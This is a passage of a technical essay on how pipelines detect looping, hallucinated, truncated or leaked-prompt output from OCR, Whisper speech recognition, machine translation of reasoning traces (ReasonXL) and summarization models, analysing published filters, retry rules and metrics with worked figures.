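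Rules that discard whole documents can multiply the loss from false flags. Reflection's pipeline drops each flagged page and discards the entire document if more than 10% of its pages contain repetition. One false flag is enough to discard a document of nine pages or fewer. If false flags hit 0.06% of pages at random, longer documents would almost never be discarded, since a 20-page report would need three false flags. But if the rate for tables were 5%, a 20-page report made up entirely of tables would have a 7.5% chance of being discarded. Statistical offices, laboratories and weather services compile such reports, and their tables are often the only place where the numbers appear.

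Reflection's detector is meant to prevent this by weighting different kinds of content differently. But its published false-positive rate covers all clean pages together, so it does not show how well the weights protect tables. Separate rates for tables, lists and running text would show this, and anyone building such a filter could calculate them from the same labelled sample.

Reflection had found a similar bias in filters for web pages. Many corpus builders use a standard set of rules from an earlier dataset, MassiveWeb, which includes limits on repetition and rules about word length, symbols and other features. Reflection applied the usual thresholds to the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in total. The repetition rules were not the only cause, but the result shows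 how badly thresholds meant for ordinary prose can work on technical text. Reflection therefore sorted pages by subject first and set separate rules for each.

A training corpus can do without some repetitive pages. Reflection uses another classifier to remove correctly transcribed indexes and bare reference lists, on the grounds that they contain little information by themselves. Wrongly flagging an index as repetitive therefore doesn't remove a page that Beam would have kept. But pages flagged for repetition count toward the 10% limit, while low-information pages don't, so in a short document one wrongly flagged index could exceed the limit and cause all the other pages to be removed. An archive needs to keep its indexes, including the dot leaders, because readers use them to find, for example, where a 1907 book mentions the kingfisher.

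## Speech transcription that checks and retries its own output

Speech recognizers built on language models fail on silence much as OCR models fail on blank pages. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was an early and widely used recognizer with a built-in defence. Its software checks each stretch of text for loops and, like olmOCR's pipeline, retries at a higher temperature if it finds one. Whisper is still heavily used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts large-v3 downloads at about 4.6 million a month, although Real Python describes OpenAI's hosted version as a legacy model.

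### Thirty seconds at a time

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Its encoder converts sound into numbers, and its decoder, in effect a language model, turns those numbers into text. Like any language model, the decoder can get stuck repeating itself.

Whisper takes in 30 seconds of audio at a time. For a longer recording, the software transcribes one window and uses the time markers in the transcript to choose where the next window starts. It first decodes each window at temperature 0, which by default means greedy decoding. If the text compresses too well or its tokens were too improbable, the software decodes the same window again, raising the temperature by 0.2 each time until the text passes both checks or the temperature reaches 1.0. It also uses the probability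 that the window contains no speech to help it drop text from silent windows.

| Measure | Whisper's limit | What a breach suggests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | below 0.42 | The text repeats itself | Retry |
| Mean log-probability | below −1 | The model gave its own text low probability | Retry |
| No-speech probability | above 0.6, with mean log-probability below −1 | The window is silent | Drop the text |

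Whisper's code inverts the compression ratio, dividing the original length by the compressed length, as Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* explains. Its published limit of 2.4 is therefore equivalent to about 0.42 when the compressed length is divided by the original. Short loops can pass this check. Four copies of "Thank you." take up 43 characters and compress to about 21 bytes, a ratio of 0.49, which passes. A fifth copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size and lowers the ratio to 0.39, which fails. The example settings in Hugging Face's *whisper large v3 turbo* use a different limit, 1.35 (0.74 when inverted), because that version compresses tokens instead of characters.

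The log-probability check flags text with high perplexity. Its threshold, a mean log-probability of −1, corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37 and a perplexity of about 2.7. Repetitive loops have low perplexity and pass this check, so Whisper also needs the compression check to catch them.

If all six attempts fail the check, Whisper keeps the last one, which engineers call failing open. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR* quotes Whisper's creators, who acknowledge that the final attempt is less likely to loop but also "less likely to be correct". A pipeline can find these segments afterwards from their temperature, log-probability and compression ratio, which the example reply in OpenAI's *Create transcription* lists for each segment. A program that requests plain text does not receive these values.

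For a time, a bug prevented retries for some loops. To save computation, the code skipped retries on windows that seemed silent. According to the notes in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, it skipped them even when the text had failed the compression check, and a later step then no longer counted the window as silent. A loop generated over silence could therefore end up in the transcript.

The original paper gives little evidence that retries help. Radford and colleagues added their safeguards one at a time and measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Beam search lowered the average over seven test sets from 11.0% to 10.6%. Adding retries changed none of the seven figures, so either the retries had no effect or the table repeats a row by mistake. But when the GDELT Project, which analyses news media, switched retries off for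 a television broadcast, repeated text replaced more than half of the transcript.

### How a loop spreads from window to window

By default, Whisper prompts the decoder with the text of the preceding windows, which keeps names and style consistent. But if that text contains a loop, the next prompt contains many copies of a phrase, and even one copy makes a phrase more probable. The decoder may then continue the loop regardless of the audio and add more copies to the following prompt. The parameter guide on Mintlify warns of such "failure loops" and advises users who see repetition to turn the prompt off.

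In Radford and colleagues' tests, the prompt lowered the average word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%. But it raised the rate from 4.6% to 6.2% on segments from Stephen Colbert's *Late Show*.

Whisper breaks the chain by starting the next window without a prompt if the current window's accepted text came from an attempt at a temperature above 0.5. This works only when the checks have forced a retry. Four copies of "Thank you." pass at temperature 0, so they go into the next prompt. The reset also doesn't help the current window, because all six attempts at it use the same prompt, including any loop in it.

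This probably explains much of the GDELT Project's result. With retries off, the temperature stays at 0 and the reset never happens, so a single loop can continue through the rest of a broadcast.

### Invented sentences that pass the checks

Whisper often transcribes silence or noise as a fluent sentence that no one said, which speech researchers call hallucination. Such a sentence doesn't repeat, so it passes the compression check. If it is a stock phrase from video subtitles, such as "Thanks for watching", its tokens can also have high probability, and then it passes the log-probability check too. In that case the silence rule keeps the sentence even if the no-speech probability is 0.99, because the rule drops text only when the log-probability is also low.

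Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often this happens with ordinary recordings. They used interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. They cut these into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and ran longer than the human transcript, and the researchers reviewed these by hand.

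They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, and segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain invented text. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or a false web address. In one recording, the speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same both times.

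In December 2023, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187 segments. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented none on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. This was a weak test because they had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and other services could fail on different ones.

### Whether newer recognizers do the same

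Other companies' models share the problem. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, ran four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls. They kept 3,611 of the segments on which the models disagreed most. Paid annotators then compared each transcript with the audio. Between 21% and 44% of these transcripts contained invented text, depending on the model, while only 1.1% on average contained loops.

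Those rates are for unusually hard audio, but they also set a minimum for the whole collection. Whisper large-v3 produced 858 faulty transcripts, so its error rate across all 57,390 segments was at least 1.5%, even if it made no such errors in the rest. That figure is not directly comparable with Koenecke and colleagues' 1.4%, because many of the errors were single invented words such as "okay".

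Recognizers built around large language models also produce text when given noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested recognizers on 1,000 clips of noise or barely audible speech. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the clips, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. Their own model, which estimates signal quality and passes that estimate to the decoder, produced text for 4.5%.

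Whisper produces words from audio without speech even more often when retries are off. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues found that large-v3 did so on 40.3% of 301,317 such files (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). Zolkepli found that Whisper did so on 61.9% of 42 silent clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech audio. None of these studies tested OpenAI's newer gpt-transcribe.

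Loops account for a larger share of faults on longer recordings than on short clips. In the 2025 study, 9.1% of the hallucinations on non-speech files involved a loop. The team then added noise before or after ten-second recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. When they added 30 seconds of noise, which made the recordings longer than a single window, they detected faults in 44.5% of transcripts, and 76% of those contained a loop.

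Whisper's own measures do a poor job of identifying transcripts that contain invented text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used the earnings-call data to train a simple classifier on the compression ratio, log-probability and no-speech probability. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 23.6%. The study's other figures imply that about 15% of the test clips contained invented text, so flagging every clip would have scored about 27%. A detector that used the decoder's internal activity scored 62% but still missed a third of the cases.

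### When a retry helps

A retry helps only if the check is right about the first attempt and the next attempt has a fresh chance of success. Suppose that a share *p* of attempts go wrong, and that the check catches a share *r* of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the good ones. If attempts are independent and the software continues until one passes, then:

share of accepted text that is bad = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

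If 5% of transcriptions are bad (*p*) and the check wrongly rejects 1% of good ones (*f*), a check that catches 99% of failures leaves 0.05% of the accepted text bad. A check that catches only 20% leaves 4.1% bad, and more retries do not lower that figure. The catch rate is close to 99% for long loops, because they compress so well, and closer to 20% for fluent inventions.

Attempts are not independent, especially at low temperatures. A temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. Suppose the model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%. At temperature 1.0, the sampler picks the second token one time in 10. At 0.6 it does so one time in 40, and at 0.2 only one time in 59,000. The first retry is therefore often almost a copy of the failed attempt. Higher temperatures make the decoder more likely to take another path before the loop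 starts, but they also produce more errors on words that were clear.

Koenecke and colleagues' figures show that failures on the same audio are strongly correlated. Since 187 segments produced 312 bad transcripts, 125 segments must have failed in both runs and 62 in only one. If one transcript of a segment was bad, the other was bad 80% of the time, compared with about 1% if the runs had been independent. These were complete runs, about a month apart for the control group and five days apart for the speakers with aphasia, rather than retries within one run. But retries also face the same pauses and background noise.

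Some of the invented sentences may have come from the retries. Koenecke and colleagues left the temperature at 0 and were surprised that the inventions changed from run to run. But according to OpenAI's API reference, when the temperature is set to 0, the service raises it automatically until the output meets certain thresholds, so sampling can still be random. Unless OpenAI changed the model between April and May, text that differed between runs probably came from a retry. In that case, the check would have correctly rejected the first attempt, but the retry would have produced a fluent invention that passed. Retries cannot be the only source of inventions, since the 40.3% rate on non-speech files came from a test with the temperature fixed at 0.

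### Removing the silence first

A voice activity detector, a small program that finds the speech in a recording, lets the pipeline cut the non-speech audio that causes loops and invented phrases before the first attempt. Barański and colleagues tested this in 2025 on speech with added noise. Whisper alone had a word error rate of 104.8%, meaning it made more errors than there were spoken words. Cutting the non-speech parts with the detector Silero reduced this to 8.0%. Deleting loops and a list of commonly invented phrases from the finished text instead reduced it to 17.1%, and the two methods together reduced it to 6.5%. However, a phrase list also deletes "Thanks for watching" when someone really says it.

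Training a model on noise paired with empty transcripts can cause the same error on a larger scale. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper trained partly on such examples. It produced text for only 16.7% of silent clips, but returned nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. He then trained large-v3 on both noise and synthetic recordings of phrases Whisper tends to invent. His best version produced text for one of the 42 silent clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the phrases when a voice spoke them, up from 69.8%. However, its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

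Whisper's checks are part of the software around the model, so switching to different software can remove them. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no settings for the compression, log-probability or no-speech limits, or for the prompt from earlier windows. A team that moves Whisper to vLLM has to write its own loop check and retries, or do without them.

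## A translated corpus of reasoning traces

Machine translation systems produced loops before Whisper existed. Their output is easier to check than a speech recognizer's because the pipeline has the source text. A refrain that repeats in a translation should also repeat in the original, so a program can compare the two.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) calls looped translations "oscillatory hallucinations". One of the paper's models turned a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas into a sentence about the United States that contained "has been in the" three times. The paper's detection rule counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence occurs in the translation and in the source, and flags the translation if its count is higher by at least two. Here the counts are 3 and 1, because no four-word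 sequence repeats in the German, so the rule just catches the fault. The stricter rule in *SALTED* (2022) would miss it, because that rule requires the most frequent word pair to occur more than ten times.

Newer translation models still get stuck in loops. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), 60% to 80% of a language model's hallucinated translations were loops by the four-word rule. Forden's *Fix TranslateGemma repetition loop* describes a translation model that repeated "e mahere" hundreds of times in Sesotho.

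General-purpose language models also fail in ways that counting n-grams cannot detect. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* and found that most of its hallucinations were translations into the wrong language, extra text, or failed attempts to translate. A pipeline that translates with such a model therefore needs other checks in addition to a loop detector.

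### Thirty million translations

*ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the largest pipelines of this kind, built to produce a corpus for teaching models to reason in languages other than English. Each sample has a prompt, a reasoning trace (the working that a model writes before its answer) and a final answer. The English samples came from ten existing datasets, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B translated them into German, French, Italian and Spanish.

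The released corpus has 2,538,450 samples in each language. Qwen translated the three parts of each sample separately, so the corpus contains about 30 million translated texts. No human annotators validated the translations, which Gurgurov and colleagues list as a limitation. Even the few examples in their paper contain errors that a reader would notice. The German and Italian versions of one multiple-choice question both begin with the wrong form of "which" ("Welcher" instead of "Welche" and "Quali" instead of "Quale").

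Automatic filters had to do all the checking. The Hugging Face dataset card, *ReasonXL SFT*, outlines them, and the paper gives the thresholds.

### Language, loops and capitals

The language filter uses fastText, a small program that identifies the language of a text. The pipeline first removes code, formulas, markup and web addresses, which look much the same in every language. It then checks the prompt, the trace, the final answer, individual paragraphs and the whole sample. Because traces are long, checking only the whole sample could miss an untranslated answer. If a 60-word answer stayed in English after a 3,000-word German trace, it would make up only 2% of the text, and the sample would still count as German.

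The pipeline rejects a sample with a language mismatch only when it can attribute the mismatch to a failed translation. Some prompts ask for a translation or a grammar exercise, so their answers should contain another language. The rule protects these multilingual tasks, but it also lets through failed translations that the pipeline cannot identify.

The loop filter rejects text with 30 identical tokens in a row, 15 identical n-grams in a row, or a compression ratio of about 0.056 or less (the paper inverts the ratio, so its limit is 18). These limits catch only severe loops. A trace consisting of one 300-character paragraph repeated ten times passes, because it has fewer than 15 copies and compresses to about 0.07 of its size. A list such as "48. Volans; 49. Volans" passes both counting rules because the number changes, and probably passes the compression rule too, since every new number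 adds a few bytes.

The compression rule also misses many loops that start late, a problem van Strien avoided by compressing only the end of each page. A text of 24,000 characters would fail the rule only if it compressed to about 1,340 bytes or less. If ordinary prose compresses to half its size, 2,700 characters of it already exceed that limit. A text that began to loop after its first ninth would then pass unless one of the counting rules caught it.

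Loose limits make sense because reasoning traces legitimately repeat equations and retry calculations. But Gurgurov and colleagues had the English original of every trace, so they could have compared each translation with its source, as Raunak and colleagues did. The old margin of two would be too strict for texts this long, because a common phrase can occur two more times in one language than in another. A margin that grew with the length of the text could catch moderate loops without penalizing traces that were already repetitive in English.

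Another filter looks for prose in capital letters. Text that the translator has put into capitals can be in the right language, free of loops and correctly formatted, so the other filters would miss it. The 2025 study of hallucinated translations found that words or phrases in capitals in the source text tended to trigger failures, as did quotation marks and web addresses.

### Leaked instructions

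Every translation request began with eight numbered instructions, such as outputting only the translated text and keeping variable names in English. Qwen sometimes wrote these instructions into its output. Gurgurov and colleagues found such leaks in 3.1% to 4.4% of samples, depending on the language.

Leaked instructions can pass all the filters described so far because they are fluent, do not repeat and may be in the target language. But a model trained on them would learn to start its reasoning about a physics problem with a reminder to preserve technical terms.

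A search for the wording of the instructions misses leaks that the model has translated or rephrased. Gurgurov and colleagues instead searched for blocks of numbered translator instructions, a method that works in any language. It found 30.4% more leaks than a literal search, so the literal search missed at least 23% of the leaks (304 of every 1,304). The search for numbered blocks also misses some leaks, because a leaked sentence may not be numbered.

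The pipeline repaired a sample by deleting the leaked block if the remaining reasoning was substantive, the final answer was not empty and the tags around the trace still matched. Otherwise it discarded the sample. In German it repaired 36,452 samples and discarded 18,487. About a third of the leaks left too little to keep, perhaps because Qwen had written the instructions in place of a translation rather than before one.

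The published figures do not fully agree. The German counts add up to 54,939 samples, or 2.2% of the released corpus, which is less than the lowest leak rate in the paper. The rates may refer to only one of the two batches in the release. The paper also counts 17.2% of samples as repaired without explaining the figure. Leaks affected at most 4.4%, so most of the repairs must have fixed something else.

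### Tags, answers and lockstep

The structural filter checks that the tags around the reasoning trace match and come in the right order, and that the final answer is not empty. It also checks that code blocks and the braces around boxed answers are closed, and looks for markers of truncated text.

The answer filter extracts a short answer, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or a boxed result, from each translation and compares it with the English answer. If the English answer is C and the Italian one is B, the pipeline rejects the sample. The filter works only when both versions contain an extractable answer, so it does not cover essays and open questions. It also does not check the reasoning. Qwen translated the answer separately from the trace, so the answer can be correct even when the trace is missing a step or contradicts it.

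Finally, the pipeline kept only samples that remained in all five languages, which left 2,797,825. It then removed 259,375 whose English text duplicated another sample's. Requiring every sample to be present in all five languages makes the corpus useful for comparisons, but one bad translation also removes four good versions. If a different 5% of samples failed in each of four languages, the corpus would lose 20% of its samples, compared with 5% if the same ones failed every time. The 2025 study suggests that failures overlap little, since few of the English sentences that failed in Chinese also failed in other languages.

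### The untranslated source as a control

Only 76.6% to 77.2% of the translations passed the checks, depending on the language. Qwen could have damaged the rest, or the checks could have wrongly flagged healthy text full of formulas and repeated calculations. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore ran the same checks on the English source, and 97.2% of it passed.

The English samples have the same content, formulas and repeated calculations as the translations, so anything the checks flag in English is either a false alarm or a fault in the original data. If the samples flagged in English also fail in translation, the remaining failures come from the translation step. The pass rates then imply that about 21% of the samples that passed in English failed after translation (1 − 0.77 ÷ 0.972).

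The control also shows that at most 2.8% of the English samples were wrongly flagged. The true figure is probably lower, because language models also wrote the English traces, and some may really loop. Van Strien had to read flagged pages to learn that most of his false flags were tables. Here, running the same program a fifth time gave a useful estimate without any reading, and any pipeline that transforms existing text can do the same.

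But the control is weaker for some checks. English source text cannot contain leaked translator instructions or fail a comparison with its own answers, so the control does not measure false alarms in those two filters. Language identification may also be more reliable in English than in Italian or Spanish, which are easier to confuse with each other in a short answer. The pass rates of the four target languages are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, which is some evidence against this, since confusion between related languages would probably affect German less. Running the checks on good human translations would test this directly.

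The control also cannot show how many faults the checks miss. Estimating that requires a sample labelled by people, like the one Reflection used for its scanned pages. Without such a sample, the 77% pass rate means only that 77% of translations triggered no check, and the share of good translations could be considerably lower.

### Would a trace cut at the cap pass?

Qwen could generate at most 6,144 tokens for each part. The corpus has about 11 billion tokens per language, an average of 4,300 per sample, mostly in the traces, so some traces were probably too long to translate within that limit unless the pipeline had already removed them.

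The model translated only the text of each trace, and the pipeline presumably added the tags afterwards. If so, a trace that stopped at the cap breaks off in the middle but still has a closing tag, which makes it harder to catch. In the first olmOCR, by contrast, the model wrote the JSON wrapper itself, so a cut page failed.

| Check | Likely result for a trace cut at 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|
| Matching tags | Passes, if the pipeline adds the tags after translation |
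| Closed code blocks and braces | Fails only if the cut falls inside one |
| Truncation markers | Passes, unless something has written a marker into the text |
| Language of each part | Passes |
| Loop rules | Passes, unless the trace was looping |
| Comparison of answers | Passes, because Qwen translated the answer separately |

The finish reason would have identified these traces without extra work, but neither the paper nor the dataset card describes checking it.

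The lengths in the paper suggest that the translated outputs are missing text. The translated prompts are 12% to 17% longer than the English ones, which is normal because these languages usually need more tokens, but the translated outputs are 5% to 7% shorter. If the outputs had grown as much as the prompts, they would be about 18% to 26% longer than they are. The download sizes on Hugging Face show a similar gap. The English files take up 17.71 GB, and the translated ones take up between 14.26 and 14.97 GB.

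Truncation is one possible explanation. Qwen may also have condensed long traces or dropped filler such as "Okay, so", and formulas and code do not get longer in translation. Compressed file sizes are weak evidence because they also depend on how predictable the text is. A condensed trace is also a faulty translation, and the filters would not detect that either.

One example in the paper shows that truncated text can look intact. In the English, French, Spanish and Italian answers, a singularity is described as a region where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. The German version has only "ist eine Region" ("is a region"), followed by a full stop. These are excerpts, so the rest may have disappeared when someone prepared the table. Either way, the German sentence is grammatically complete and has no broken tag or bracket that a filter could detect.

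The corpus is public, so anyone could settle the question with van Strien's token check, using Qwen's tokenizer and looking for a cluster of traces at 6,144 tokens.

Comparing the length of each part with its English source would also catch shorter losses. The ratio should be fairly stable within a language, so a German trace only half as long as the original would stand out. Capping the output length also limits loops. Forden halved the cap for the looping Sesotho translator from 4,096 tokens to 2,048, because the source texts were usually under 500 tokens and a good translation would never need that much space. For reasoning traces, a fixed cap is either too low for the longest texts or too high for the short ones, so a cap proportional to each source's length would work better.

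Translating long texts in pieces would also reduce the risk. FineTranslations, another machine-translated corpus, stores matching chunks of the original and the translation, according to InfoQ (2026). A missing or shortened chunk is easier to find than a missing ending in a long trace. But a reasoning trace refers back to earlier steps, and a translator working chunk by chunk might translate the same term differently in different chunks.

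### What a second model can judge

Gurgurov and colleagues also had a small language model assess the translations. The model is one of three from *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), all trained to label documents on 18 properties, such as educational value and writing quality. They had already used the same model to select the English samples.

In the rubric, the label "complete content" means that at least 90% of a document is real content rather than menus, links and other parts of a web page. A trace that stops in the middle of a sentence can get this label, so it is not evidence that the translations are free of truncation. A separate property, content integrity, covers missing text and has the label "fragment" for documents that break off, but the results for the translations do not include it.

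This is harder to notice because the dataset card says the English labels transfer directly to the translations. The selection kept only English samples labeled "complete" for content integrity. A German translation missing its last third would inherit that label from its English original.

A second model is useful for judging general writing quality, but it is a weak test of translation because it reads the German text without the English and cannot detect when a fluent sentence changes the original meaning. Idahl and colleagues measured its reliability by comparing its labels with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, and the best version scored 0.779 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They note that the two models may share errors that human reviewers would notice. Their software also forces every reply into a valid set of labels, so valid labels don't show whether the reply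 made sense.

### What the training results can show

Gurgurov and colleagues then trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, to reason in each of the four languages. They fine-tuned it on the traces, then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition. In two languages the trained model matched or exceeded the original model's performance when reasoning in English, and in the other two it recovered most of that performance. The average score on six general tests fell from 81.4 to between 78.2 and 80.8. The corpus is therefore good enough to teach a model to reason in another language, which would be unlikely if most of the traces were broken.

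These results are weak evidence about the effect of a small share of bad samples, because average scores can hide severe failures on particular inputs. Raunak and colleagues paired each of 21 German sentences with a thousand unrelated English ones and added these 21,000 wrong pairs to the training data of a German–English system, where they made up about 12%. The model scored 34.03 on a standard test, slightly higher than the 33.65 of a model trained without the wrong pairs, but 16 of its translations of the 21 sentences looped.

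Lower scores would not prove that the corpus was bad either. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that making models reason in the user's language reduces their accuracy, so scores might fall even if the translations were perfect. Measuring the filters' effect would require training one model on the filtered corpus and another on an unfiltered corpus of the same size.

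The Spanish model did develop one visible fault, putting plain statements inside question marks, often starting them with "¿Espera, pero" ("wait, but"). Gurgurov and colleagues added a penalty to reinforcement learning to suppress this. They do not trace the fault to the corpus, but it may have come from there, since English traces are full of "Wait, but" and a translator could easily turn that into a question. If so, the faulty sentences would have passed every filter, because they are in Spanish, do not loop, and leave the tags and the final answer intact.

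## Machine-written summaries

A broken summary is harder to recognize than a broken translation because a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, while a passage missing from a translation is always a fault.

Early neural summarizers often repeated themselves, and researchers tackled this during generation instead of filtering the results. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) kept a running total of the attention each source word had received and trained the model with a penalty for returning to the same words. After a short extra round of training, about 1% of the total, the model's summaries contained roughly as many repeated n-grams as human ones. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) observed that human news summaries almost never repeat a three-word sequence, so it gave zero probability to any word that would complete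 a repeated one. This prevents exact repeats of three or more words, but also means a summary can mention the "Bank of England" only once.

### A model that looped on familiar inputs

Loops can return when someone retrains a modern model for a special purpose. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, wanted to know whether training on financial text makes a model invent figures. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, and trained several versions:

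| Training examples | Outputs flagged for an invented sum of money |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.4% |
| 1,000 financial writing tasks | 82.5% |
| 3,500 financial writing tasks | 64.6% |
| 3,500 mixed: 1,000 writing tasks, 500 questions and answers, 2,000 calculations | 90.8% |

The test had 240 inputs. Of these, 160 were synthetic financial texts and 80 were excerpts from 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file. Half of each group contained explicit amounts.

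Only the version trained on 3,500 writing tasks looped. On 27 of 27 synthetic inputs, it repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the token cap. It looped occasionally on real excerpts without amounts and hardly ever on those with amounts. The 27 are probably the synthetic inputs in a sample of 50 that two annotators read, not the full 160. Even so, all 27 would be unlikely to loop unless about 90% or more of the synthetic inputs caused loops.

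Li and Liu attribute the loops to overfitting. The writing tasks were synthetic and had very uniform sentences, so the model learned the sentence pattern without learning when to stop. The other versions support this explanation, since training on 1,000 of the same tasks or on 3,500 mixed examples caused no loops. Short inputs cannot be the whole cause, because the model also looped on the longer synthetic texts. But Li and Liu trained only one model of this kind, so the result might not recur.

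Blecher and colleagues' Nougat looped more often on unfamiliar documents, but this model looped on inputs that closely resembled its training data. A team that tests only unusual inputs could miss these loops.

### Correct figures in a broken summary

Most of the repeated figures were correct. A check for invented numbers looks up each figure in the source, so it accepts a correct revenue figure no matter how often the output repeats it. The check flagged at least 75 of the synthetic outputs, because 155 outputs contained an invented sum and only 80 inputs were real. But it flagged them for the invented sum, and would pass a loop that contained only correct figures.

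Looping can improve a model's score. More training on the same tasks seemed to reduce invention from 82.5% to 64.6%, but a model that repeats one sentence for its whole output has little room to invent anything else. Li and Liu call this "omission by repetition" and advise caution about the drop. In one passage they describe the drop as a lower bound on the real improvement, but if loops hide inventions, it is more likely an upper bound. They also write that the loops do not affect the 26-point gap between this version and the mixed one, but that gap is measured from the same 64.6%, so the loops probably exaggerate it too.

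A loop check would have exposed the problem, but some of the checks described so far would miss it in such short texts. The cap was typically 128 to 256 tokens, and 256 tokens can hold about twelve copies of a 20-token sentence. Van Strien's compression check only examines outputs of at least 3,000 characters, and the ReasonXL filter looks for 15 identical n-grams in a row. Twelve exact copies would pass both, but their repetition score of 0.92 is above any sensible threshold.

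Testing only on the 80 real excerpts would have shown the model looping occasionally, which a team might have accepted. The model could then have failed on routine templated documents if they resembled its training data. Testing only on synthetic inputs would have exposed the loops but understated how often the model invented sums. Among inputs with explicit amounts, the version trained on 1,000 tasks invented sums for 58.8% of synthetic inputs and 90% of real ones.

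### Cleaning summaries for a training set

Synthetic summaries can also become training data for other models. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the human and synthetic data that a fixed budget can buy. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote Reddit-style posts and two summaries of each, and a judge model picked the better summary. The researchers produced a second dataset of helpful conversations in a similar way.

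They report that cleaning removed roughly half of the raw generations. Their counts show a large difference between the two datasets, with a loss of 51% for conversations (from 214,528 to 105,128) and 29% for summaries (from 154,432 to 109,639). These losses include a few hundred ties in the judge's votes. The cleaning had several aims:

| Cleaning step | Target |
|---|---|
| Discard a document if any 5-gram occurs in it more than twice | Loops |
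| Add missing speaker labels, and cut the text where the model starts writing the other speaker's turn (conversations only) | Broken format |
| Discard a document if it contains a 5-gram found in more than 5% of all documents | Stock phrases |
| Delete openings such as "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post" | Style |
| Discard documents so that lengths match those in human data | Length |

The share removed therefore does not measure how often the output was degenerate. Banerjee and colleagues do not give counts for each step, but they note that the two 5-gram rules removed few summaries. Since deleting an opening does not discard the document, the length filter probably removed most of the 29%. It may also have caught some loops, because text that runs to the cap is unusually long.

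The loop rule is so strict that a long post containing "the head of my department" three times would break it. This matters little for synthetic data, since each example cost about two cents, but the same rule could seriously damage an archive or a set of human-written documents.

The length filter reduced the average length of the summarization data by 18%, from 488 tokens to 402. The prompts asked for posts of 200 to 400 words and summaries of only two or three sentences, so these figures must include the posts and do not show how much the summaries changed. Models trained on this data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human summaries and 469 for untrained models.

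None of the steps looks specifically for unfinished text. Some of the trained models often stopped mid-sentence, and did so more often when trained on more synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B's share of unfinished summaries rose from 1.6% to 8.1% as spending on training data rose from $300 to $1,000, while a judge model chose its summaries less and less often.

### Why a cut-off summary looks finished

A four-sentence summary that loses its last sentence can still pass for a complete summary of three sentences. It has no closing bracket to check for and no required length. A reader who has not seen the source may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

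Standard quality scores can also miss the loss. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cut words from the end of good summaries of news articles and scored what was left against summaries by other people. Several popular scores, including versions of ROUGE and BERTScore, did not fall as they should have. These scores combine precision, the share of the summary that matches the reference, with recall, the share of the reference that the summary covers.

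A simple count of shared words shows how this can happen. If a 60-word summary shares 30 words with a 60-word reference, precision and recall are both 0.5. Removing the last 20 words, 5 of which matched, raises precision to 25/40, or 0.625, and lowers recall to 25/60, or 0.417. The F1 score stays at 2 × 25 ÷ (40 + 60) = 0.5. He et al. suspect that this happens in news because different people's summaries agree more at the beginning than at the end. They recommend reporting recall separately or giving it more weight.

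An average BERTScore can hide lost content in general answers as well as in summaries. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that ends a model's answer early to save tokens. The rule met its preset BERTScore limits on all three models, but an audit in the paper showed that it merely cut answers off. In the audited answers, it removed 56 sentences with new content and none of the 12 redundant ones. About half of the test answers were too short for the rule to cut, which kept the average score up.

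### Length, punctuation and the finish reason

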